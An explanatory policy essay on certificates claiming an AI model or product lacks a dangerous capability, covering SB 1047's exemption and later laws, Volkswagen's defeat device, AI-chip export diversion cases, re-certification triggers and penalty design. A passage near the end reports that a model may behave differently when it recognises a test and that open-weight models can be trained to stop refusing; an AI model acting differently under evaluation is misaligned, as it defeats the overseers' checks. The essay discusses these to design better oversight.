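The first came before training, when the developer had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could, it sent a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certificate giving its reasons. If it could not, it could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model's files, prepare a way to shut the model down and write a safety protocol with tests that outsiders could repeat. It also could not start training while an unreasonable risk of one of the four harms remained.

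The second point came after training, when a developer that had not yet made a determination had to test the finished model to see whether the developer could now make one. If so, the developer sent the division a certificate with its methods and results. Otherwise, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained, and had to certify its compliance with the law every year.

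The developer had 90 days to submit the certificate after training, but no later than 30 days after release. A model could therefore be in public use for a month before the state learned why its developer considered it harmless. The division also had no explicit power to reject a determination. It could advise the attorney general about violations, but the developer's own decision exempted it from the other duties.

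There is no model to test before training, so the bill allowed a comparison instead. A developer qualified if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". *thoughts on sb 1047*, a commentary on the bill, points out that only the developers of the most powerful models would have had to make their case from scratch. A company two years behind the leaders could have relied on others' earlier work.

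The comparison could miss specialised knowledge, because the relevant benchmarks measured general performance. A model trained heavily on virology could score lower than an exempt model on all of them and still know more about viruses. By April the bill also required that the model have no greater general capability than the one it was compared with, but this did not solve the problem, because the four harms depend on particular tasks. Wiener told the Senate committee that training with more computing power improves average performance predictably, but improves performance on any single task less predictably.

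### Honest mistakes

The February text had no protection for honest mistakes. By March, a developer that made a good-faith error counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. This protected a developer whose own tests after training showed that its earlier forecast was wrong, but not one whose customer discovered the capability six months after release.

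In that case, the developer had to show that its determination was reasonable. Under the bill, a determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, and reached the wrong conclusion as a result. A weakness was foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and standard-setting bodies, had identified it by the release date.

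This is a better knowledge standard than "to the best of our knowledge", because a court can check who identified a weakness and when. But the text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have lost its protection because of a test result in a rival's private files.

The bill also lacked a clear duty, like the one in Section 889, to report a later discovery. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The 16 April version of the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) included the theft of a model's files among those incidents, but not if the developer had certified the model as harmless. If the developer was wrong, the state might never have heard that someone had stolen a dangerous model.

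The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Anyone who lied in the certificate could also face prosecution for perjury.

### From determination to exemption to veto

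In April Wiener renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to consider whether they qualified. The February version had required only the certificate submitted before training to be made under penalty of perjury. The April version extended this to the certificate submitted after training and the yearly certificate of compliance, so developers who declined the exemption also had to certify under penalty of perjury.

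By 5 June the text required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A capability now counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a non-exempt model. This excluded help that people could already get from an exempt model, so one mistaken exemption could have justified others.

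Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee said it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed. It also argued that, since the bill assumed that models above a certain size were risky, it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists an amended version dated 20 June.

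The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol, assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and take reasonable precautions. The developer still had to certify its compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The officer who signed also had to describe the documents they had reviewed, the testing that supported the certificate, and the outside parties they had relied on. This improved on the original certificate because an outsider could check whether the officer had done that work.

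Some of the bill's supporters regretted the removal of the exemption. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi argued that it had done an excellent job of protecting harmless models from needless rules, and that opponents had wilfully misrepresented it. Without it, a developer well behind the leaders had to carry out all the duties even for a model plainly weaker than those already on sale.

The threat of perjury charges lasted until August, when Wiener agreed to amend the bill again. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the changes made the penalties for false statements to the authorities purely civil. The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Supporters noted in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that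 the amendments also limited civil penalties for violations that caused no harm. According to Tech Policy Press, the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute*, 2025). He also objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The exemption had been removed three months earlier, so his veto was not a judgment on certificates of absence.

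### Which objections the text supports

The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups argued that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", in which they had to test a model to show that it was safe but could not train it until they had shown this. The bill's text does not support this objection. Even in February, a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination, and it could train the model either way if it took the precautions. The Senate committee's staff pointed this out, and expected most developers to be unable to make a determination before training. The Assembly committee nevertheless repeated the objection in June as a reason for removing the exemption.

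A weaker version of the objection is sound. A certificate signed before training is a forecast, but the bill treated it much like a test result. Developers without a determination had to test their models after training, while those that had made one in advance could skip this step. It would have been safer to accept an early certificate only provisionally and require the developer to test the finished model.

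The bill did not require proof that a capability was absent, though critics also complained that nobody can prove a negative. The phrase "reasonably exclude" left room for doubt, and the June wording made this explicit. Developers' main difficulty was not knowing how much doubt was acceptable. One developer might read "reasonable margin" as a score 10% below the danger level and another as 50% below, and neither could know in advance whether a court would agree. The Senate committee's staff shared some of this concern, calling the language "arguably overly vague".

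CalChamber (2024) called the penalties excessively harsh, citing the perjury provision as an example. The usual reply is mostly right that an honest engineer has nothing to fear, because perjury requires a knowing falsehood. But California's Penal Code treats a person who states something without qualification, not knowing whether it is true, like a person who knows it is false. An officer who wrote only "this model has no hazardous capability" would have taken a real risk. The bill required the certificate to give the basis for its conclusion, so the officer could avoid this risk by describing the tests, reporting the results and explaining what they inferred from them.

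Some cautious officers would still have refused to sign. That would have been acceptable in the original design, since a developer too unsure to sign would have had to take precautions. A bigger weakness was that the bill did not specify who should sign the certificate of absence. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate of compliance, but for the exemption a company could have chosen an employee who had seen only the favourable results and sincerely believed them.

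### An exemption rewards weak testing

The Assembly committee's second and stronger reason for removing the exemption was that it gave developers an incentive to test badly, since only those that found a hazardous capability had to pay for precautions.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and that the precautions cost $30 million. When the capability is present, a careful test detects it 80% of the time and a cursory test 10% of the time. Neither test raises false alarms.

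| Rule and test | Expected cost of precautions | Chance of a dangerous model without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption, careful test | $4.8 million | 4% |
| Exemption, cursory test | $0.6 million | 18% |
| Duty applies whatever the test finds | $30 million | 0% |

With an exemption, the developer saves an average of $4.2 million by testing badly, plus the extra cost of a careful test. A large enough penalty for unreasonable certificates could cancel that saving, but only if someone was likely to discover the error. If the duty applies whatever the test finds, the developer saves nothing on precautions by missing the capability.

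The universal duty is expensive, as thezvi argued. In the example, four out of five developers spend $30 million on precautions that their models do not need. They also have less reason to test their models, since they must take the precautions whatever the result.

The June version of SB 1047 was a compromise between the two. It would have required every developer to protect its model, be able to shut it down and report incidents. Any other safeguards only had to be "reasonable", and a developer with good evidence that its model could not cause serious harm could argue that light ones were enough. Such evidence could still save money, so some of the incentive to test badly remained. But a mistaken claim would have done less damage, because the basic protections would have stayed in place.

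A legislator can apply the same principle to the duties in a law. Those that are easy to meet, such as reporting the theft of a model, should apply to every large model. More burdensome duties can depend on test results, provided that someone other than the developer repeats a sample of the tests.

### What later laws ask for

Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It does not require developers to claim that a model lacks a capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the text of 5 September, describes a law that relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments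 with each new model.

An earlier version, from July, still partly reflected the exemption, requiring a developer to explain how, if at all, it excluded models from its safety protocol for posing no material catastrophic risk. The September analysis lists no such provision, and the framework applies to the developer's frontier models generally.

A developer may still announce that a model lacks a capability, as Anthropic does when it reports that a model is below CB-2. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. This covers more than perjury would, because a developer that sincerely declares a model harmless after a weak test has acted in good faith but may not have been reasonable.

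The penalty is much weaker than in SB 1047. The legislature cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue would risk at most about 0.2% of its revenue for a violation. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which Illinois has since adopted.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after the legislature accepted changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first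 violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the original SB 1047. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.

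The provider must persuade the Commission, which can reject its arguments, whereas under SB 1047 the developer decided for itself. A provider in Europe still saves money if it finds nothing, but it has to show its evidence to an authority that does not share the saving. How much protection this gives depends on whether the Commission's staff can recognise a weak test and will ask for more when they see one. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

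US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that don't. Developers could not avoid the tests by certifying that their models were harmless.

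| Law or bill | Role of a claim of absence | What the developer gains from it | What applies either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Optional, certified under penalty of perjury | Freedom from most duties | Some incident reporting |
| SB 1047, after June 2024 | Evidence in the risk assessment | Possibly lighter safeguards | Security, shutdown, protocol, yearly certificate |
| SB 53 | Optional, but must not be false or misleading | No exemption | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
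| RAISE Act | Optional, with penalties for false statements | No exemption | Published framework, incident reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Argument submitted to the Commission | Freedom from the systemic-risk duties, if accepted | Notification and the basic duties for general-purpose models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None | No exemption | Federal evaluation before release |

A buyer can combine the European and federal approaches in a contract. It can invite the supplier to argue that the capability is absent, have its own evaluators judge the argument, and keep the duties to secure the model and report incidents in force whatever the evaluators conclude.

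## Checking after the certificate is signed

Evaluators who accept a supplier's argument in March have judged the product as it was then. If the supplier changes it by summer, the certificate may be false although nobody lied. Other certificates are false from the first day, as those for Volkswagen's diesel cars were for seven model years, and only a later check exposes them.

### How a true certificate becomes false

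| What happens after signing | Example | Matching tool |
|---|---|---|
| The product changes | A software update adds a function | New certificate after a defined change |
| A supplier changes | A subcontractor switches to a banned maker's cameras | Duty to report |
| Tests improve | A new method finds what the old one missed | Expiry date |
| The goods move | A buyer resells its servers abroad | Inspection on site |
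| Staff learn that the claim is false | An engineer sees a failed test that managers ignore | Protected channel to the relying party |

A clause that requires a new certificate after "any material change" leaves the certifier to decide what is material. A list of events that both sides can observe, such as a new software version or a new factory, works better. The list should be short enough that the supplier does not have to repeat a costly test after every trivial change, such as a spelling correction.

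A duty to report covers changes that only the certifier can see. It has to apply to subcontractors too, because the main contractor can't report a change of supplier it hasn't been told about.

An expiry date deals with changes that nobody can list in advance. If a claim has a chance h of becoming false each month, the chance that it has become false after t months is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ.

Suppose the chance h that a certified claim becomes false in any given month is 3%, an invented figure. The chance that it has become false within a year is then about 31%, and a relying party that will accept no more than 10% needs the certificate to expire after three months. Nobody knows h exactly, but the parties can estimate it from how often similar claims have failed. An expiry date also means that the supplier needs evidence to renew the certificate, instead of the authority needing grounds to withdraw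 it.

On-site inspection requires a right of entry, which the relying party should obtain before the sale, while the buyer still wants something from that party. A protected channel lets employees report to the relying party without going through their managers, and the firm is forbidden to punish them for doing so.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Carmakers must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet federal emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The agency then issues a certificate of conformity for one model year. In its application, the maker must disclose and justify any software that reduces the emission controls under particular conditions. Software that weakens the controls in normal driving without a permitted reason is a "defeat device", and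 the EPA cannot certify a car that has one (EPA, 2015). A maker that applies for a certificate is therefore also stating that the car has no such device.

The official test takes place in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. According to EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software detected the test from readings that included the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had run and the position of the steering wheel. A driver hardly needs to steer on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a test and reduced them in normal driving. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of pollutants, at up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

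The research that exposed this began as a search for clean diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, and hoped to find examples in America, where the limits were stricter. It hired Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), engineers at West Virginia University, who had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

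ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes tests of three diesel cars between March and May 2013, using portable instruments that measured the exhaust as the cars drove. The tests included set routes in California that covered varied driving conditions, and a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres in one car, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the California regulator's laboratory.

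Both of those cars were Volkswagens, and both passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide standard and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the standard on the road, which made it unlikely that the instruments were reading too high. Two Volkswagens are a tiny sample, but cars of one model run the same software, so a single car can reveal a fault in the design.

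After the engineers submitted their report in May 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame. It announced a voluntary recall that December, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers. California's regulator tested recalled cars in 2015 and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulator and the EPA then made clear that they would not certify the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained why. On 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator that the cars had a defeat device.

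EPA's notice of 18 September covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015, as Automotive News' *VW Accused of Using 'Defeat Device' Software in 482,000 Diesels* (2015) reported. On 2 November EPA sent another notice, this one for some cars with 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen and Audi officials told the agency on 19 November that the problem extended to all their 3.0-litre diesels since model year 2009, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

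In a 2016 settlement over the 2.0-litre cars, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair them and to reduce pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including importing cars using false statements, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

Volkswagen finally answered the questions raised by the road tests because it needed a new certificate. If one certificate had covered the design indefinitely, Volkswagen could have kept selling the cars while it argued about technical faults, and the regulators would have had to prove their case before they could stop the sales.

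The statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its plea also records that some engineers objected to the software in about 2006, and that a supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught. In August 2015 an employee told the California regulator, against instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently on rollers than on the road. A protected reporting channel might have brought that information out years earlier, though the engineers who objected might still have kept quiet for the sake of their careers. Some laws therefore also provide financial rewards for informants.

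According to the same statement, an update made the deception worse. Volkswagen engineers suspected that some cars were wrongly staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. They made the software better at recognising a test by using the angle of the steering wheel, and installed the new version in customers' cars, telling regulators and customers that it would improve the cars. Requiring a new certificate after each update would not have stopped this if the regulators had only repeated the laboratory test.

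### Conditions that the certifier did not choose

Volkswagen could prepare for the laboratory test because it knew every detail in advance, so the cars would have kept passing however many times they were tested on rollers. Road tests worked because the software could not distinguish them from ordinary driving, and because the engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Similarly, the factories in Gujarat did not know when the back-checks would happen.

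EPA changed its methods within a week of its notice of violation. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act* (2015) reports that the agency wrote to tell all manufacturers it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices. An EPA official said the agency would not tell them what those tests were.

The unannounced part can be small. A relying party can keep the standard test to compare products fairly, and repeat a few measurements under conditions that it varies and keeps secret. A big difference between the two sets of results is a reason to investigate.

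Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. Laboratory-certified diesel cars and vans emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit in real-world driving, according to a study summarised by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, and many makers had designed their cars closely around the test. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder later measured Jeeps at 4 to 8 times the standard in urban and rural driving, and Ram pickup trucks at up to about 25 times the standard on the highway (*On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*).

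ICCT reviewed European cars built before road testing began there in 2017 and tried to separate poor design from cheating. It set emission thresholds above which it considered a defeat device likely, and found "suspicious" levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. Because ICCT chose the thresholds itself, based on expected engine behaviour and tests of other vehicles, the result is better evidence of how widespread high emissions were than of how many makers cheated. Establishing the cause requires examining the software or getting the maker to explain it.

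### False end-use statements for AI chips

Export rules for AI chips restrict where the chips can go, and a buyer can change the destination after every test is over. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced Nvidia chips to China. Until November 2026, they generally didn't need one for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so a signed statement that the user was in one of those countries could take the place of a licence.

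The clearest example of a false certificate of absence has been alleged but not proven. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not destined for China. Six hundred contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say he and two others, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, intended to send the servers to China.

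In this case the check came before delivery. In January 2024 English asked the server company to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its compliance review. The company noticed that Zheng's firm was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not, and the sale fell through. That April, prosecutors say, English signed another end-use statement for 500 servers, naming a different Thai company, and that sale also fell through. The government charged the three men in March 2026.

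In another case, inspections took place after delivery, and prosecutors say the defendants had prepared for them. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the case against Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, with false records showing that it was the end user. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes, including about $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

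In August 2025, Super Micro sent a compliance team to check. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say it was counting non-working replicas. The day before a US Commerce Department officer was due to inspect in December, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

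Sun pleaded guilty on 12 November 2026. His four counts include conspiracies to break export controls, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports, so the allegations against them remain unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

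Counting boxes was a weak test because a replica passes it. The inspectors could have picked five servers at random and asked the buyer to switch them on and run a calculation. If half of the servers were replicas, five random picks would include at least one replica about 97% of the time. The inspectors could also have given less notice. In the UNIDIR weapons exercise, the host had one hour to stop vehicles from leaving the base, and nobody could replace 2,000 servers in an hour.

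Three more cases follow much the same pattern. The sources are the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), and the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

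| Company | What the papers concealed | Warning signs or evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | Type of goods and their recipients; at least $160 million worth of chips exported or nearly exported | More than $50 million in transfers from China | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Chinese destination of 400 chips (alleged) | An estate agency that never sold property; $3.89 million in transfers from China | Four people charged in November 2025; agents had stopped two further shipments |
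| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers declared for Malaysia and Singapore went on to China (alleged); over $300 million | An email to a Malaysian official saying that all 27 servers in one order had gone to China | Owner charged in autumn 2026 |

A seller could have spotted some of this without going abroad. Hao Global had been dormant since 2014 when it agreed to buy 7,032 chips for about $161 million, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). An order for supercomputers from an estate agency is just as odd. A seller can easily ask who the buyer is, who is paying, and where the machines would go, none of which is established by a signature on an end-use statement.

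Relabelling is harder to catch. Prosecutors in the Texas investigation also accuse Fanyue Gong of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent company, and of shipping the chips as generic computer parts. They accuse Benlin Yuan of helping to arrange inspectors who would not say that the goods were going to China. Both men have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

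These cases cannot show how often false end-use statements succeed, because they include only schemes that investigators discovered. Some of those schemes still lasted a long time. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes charges from August 2025 against two people who ran a company called ALX Solutions, over alleged illegal exports from October 2022 to July 2025. Punishment can also be mild. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

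Chips can also move without a false export certificate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which later leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. An official must now approve exports that previously needed only a statement from the buyer, but the official still has to find out where the chips go afterwards. The promises about users in the January 2026 export rule depend on the same kind of checking.

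### Changes that should void a model's certificate

An AI model can change more easily than a car and move more easily than a chip. Its certificate should stop applying when any of the following happens:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | How the buyer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers that make up the model) | It is a different model, even if the name is the same | The digital fingerprint no longer matches |
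| Further training, by the supplier or the buyer | Examples of successful attacks can bring out an ability that prompts did not | Fingerprint and training records |
| New tools | A model that can run programs or use other accounts can take steps it could previously only describe | Compare the installed tools with the list in the certificate |
| Longer run time or more computing | The model can make more attempts and correct more mistakes | Time limits and usage records |

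The last two changes do not alter the fingerprint, so a buyer who checks only the files will miss them. Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's practice network were still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed, yet an employee who raises a time limit from one hour to three days may not think of it as changing the model. The buyer should therefore set the limits in its own systems, where raising them requires someone's approval.

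If the certificate depends on safeguards, a change to a filter or to who has access should void it too, even if the model is the same, because the claim was that people could not get past the safeguards.

Some changes that produce a new fingerprint don't need the full test. For example, a supplier may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which alters the files and usually makes the model slightly weaker. The contract can suspend the certificate after any change in the weights, restore it after a short fixed set of tests if the change is on an agreed list, and require the full test plan for any other change. If every change required the full plan, the supplier might put off harmless security fixes to avoid the cost of testing.

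Many buyers never receive the model's files, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. These buyers can't compute a fingerprint, so they have to rely on the supplier's record of which version answered each request. They can partly check that record by running the same secret set of tasks every month. A sudden change in the results suggests that the model has changed, although ordinary variation can hide a small change.

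A supplier could also treat test accounts differently from other customers, for example by sending their requests to a weaker model. The model may also behave differently on its own if it recognises a test, as OpenAI found that Astra could. In either case the buyer would be testing something other than what it uses, as regulators did with Volkswagen's cars. The buyer can make tests harder to recognise by running them from ordinary accounts, spacing them out among everyday work and building them from its own files. It can also search records of normal use for steps towards the forbidden attack. Disguised tests cannot include everything an open test would, so they should supplement open tests, not replace them.

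### Why nobody can recall published weights

Volkswagen could buy back its cars because they were large, registered and few enough to trace. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy them. If someone discovers a dangerous capability a year later, the developer can remove the download from its website and ask others to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on private computers. It doesn't know who has them, and they work without any connection to the developer.

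The developer also cannot prevent the changes that void a certificate. People can train the model further, give it new tools and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. A licence can forbid these changes, and a company with a reputation to protect may obey it, but an attacker won't. Safeguards offer little protection because users can train the model not to refuse, or run it without the developer's filters.

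An expiry date is therefore much less useful for a published model. It can require a ministry to stop using its own copy, and the ministry can still fix the version, tools and time limits on its own network. But the expiry date doesn't affect copies that other people hold. To protect the public, an authority has to judge before publication what determined users could get the model to do over several years, including by training it further, and ask for a correspondingly wide margin below the capability threshold.

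A developer can make that judgement easier by first offering the model only through its own computers. Outside testers would get several months to try to bring out the capability, including by training the model further under supervision. If they succeeded, the developer could still withdraw the model.

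## Setting penalties for false certificates

A ministry may discover that a certificate was false only after the attack it feared has happened. The penalty therefore has to deter suppliers from signing false certificates, by making the expected loss from lying greater than the gain. The size of the penalty needed depends mainly on how likely the ministry is to detect the lie.

### How large the penalty has to be

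In the invented example, the supplier expects a $20 million profit on a $100 million contract. Suppose it knows that its model can carry out the forbidden attack, and that removing the capability would cost the whole $20 million. It then earns nothing by being honest, whether it fixes the model or gives up the sale. If it lies, it keeps the $20 million unless the ministry catches it, in which case it loses the profit and pays a penalty of F million dollars. If p is the chance that the ministry catches it, a lie earns on average

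20(1 − p) − pF

million dollars. Lying stops paying when

F > 20(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of catching the lie (p) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 million |
| 5% | $380 million |
| 10% | $180 million |
| 25% | $60 million |
| 50% | $20 million |

The chance p must account for every step between the lie and payment of the penalty. If somebody discovers 40% of lies, the ministry can prove half of those, and it is willing to punish half of those it can prove, p is only 10%. Deterrence also depends on the supplier's own estimate of p, so a manager who believes that nobody checks will ignore a penalty that looks large enough on paper.

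US law on defrauding the government sets damages at three times the government's loss. If a court treated the whole $100 million price as the loss, the supplier would owe $300 million on top of its lost profit. That would deter it only if p were above 6.25%. If the court decided that the model was still worth $70 million, the loss would be $30 million and the damages $90 million. p would then have to be above 18%.

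Raising the fine, F, looks cheaper than raising the chance of detection, p, because it requires only a change in the law rather than paying more inspectors. In Spengler's summary, the economist Gary Becker showed in 1968 that the highest penalty combined with the least detection effort deters best. That argument treats p as fixed by the authority's budget, but officials may change how often they check when the penalty changes.

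### Why doubling the penalty may change nothing

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent who reacts to one's choices as if he were the weather. Leaving an umbrella at home doesn't make rain more likely, but police patrol less when drivers obey the speed limit, and drivers then speed more.

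The ministry and the supplier can play the same game. Suppose that a check costs the ministry $2 million and always exposes a lie, and that an unchecked lie costs it $50 million on average. The penalty is $180 million. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Ministry checks | Ministry does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier lies | Supplier −180, ministry −2 | Supplier +20, ministry −50 |
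| Supplier is honest | Supplier 0, ministry −2 | Supplier 0, ministry 0 |

No fixed pair of choices by the ministry and the supplier is stable. If the ministry always checks, the supplier stays honest, and the ministry can then save $2 million by not checking. If it stops checking, the supplier lies, and the ministry has reason to check again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the ministry checks at random and the supplier lies at random, each with a particular probability.

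If the ministry checks a share q of certificates, the supplier is indifferent between lying and being honest when 20(1 − q) = 180q, which gives q = 10%. If a share f of certificates is false, the ministry is indifferent between checking and not checking when the cost of a check equals the expected cost of an unchecked lie, so 2 = 50f and f = 4%.

If the supplier's loss doubles to $360 million, the first equation becomes 20(1 − q) = 360q, and the check rate falls to about 5%. The second equation does not contain the penalty, so 4% of certificates are still false. The ministry spends less on checks, but slightly more false certificates get past it, so its average cost stays at $2 million per certificate.

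In this game, only a change to the ministry's own costs reduces lying. A check that cost $1 million would bring the share of false certificates down to 2%. The share would rise to 20% if the officials who decide on checks felt only $10 million of the $50 million loss, perhaps because the attack would hit another department. Tsebelis (1990) reached the same conclusion in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, arguing that the way to reduce crime is to change what the police gain and lose by enforcing the law.

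Tsebelis accepted that a higher penalty reduces violations in the short run, until enforcers relax. He cited a 1978 review as indirect support for his long-run claim, but this support is weak because the review found too little valid evidence to confirm that penalties deter.

Later work disputes the result. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that the paradox disappears in finite populations. The exact 4% figure therefore deserves little trust, but the warning about officials who relax after a penalty rises is still sound.

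### Announcing a check rate and keeping to it

The ministry can avoid this result by publicly committing to a check rate before the supplier decides. If it promises to check 11% of certificates and keeps the original penalty, the supplier would lose an average of $2 million by lying, so it is honest. The ministry then spends an average of $220,000 per certificate instead of losing $2 million.

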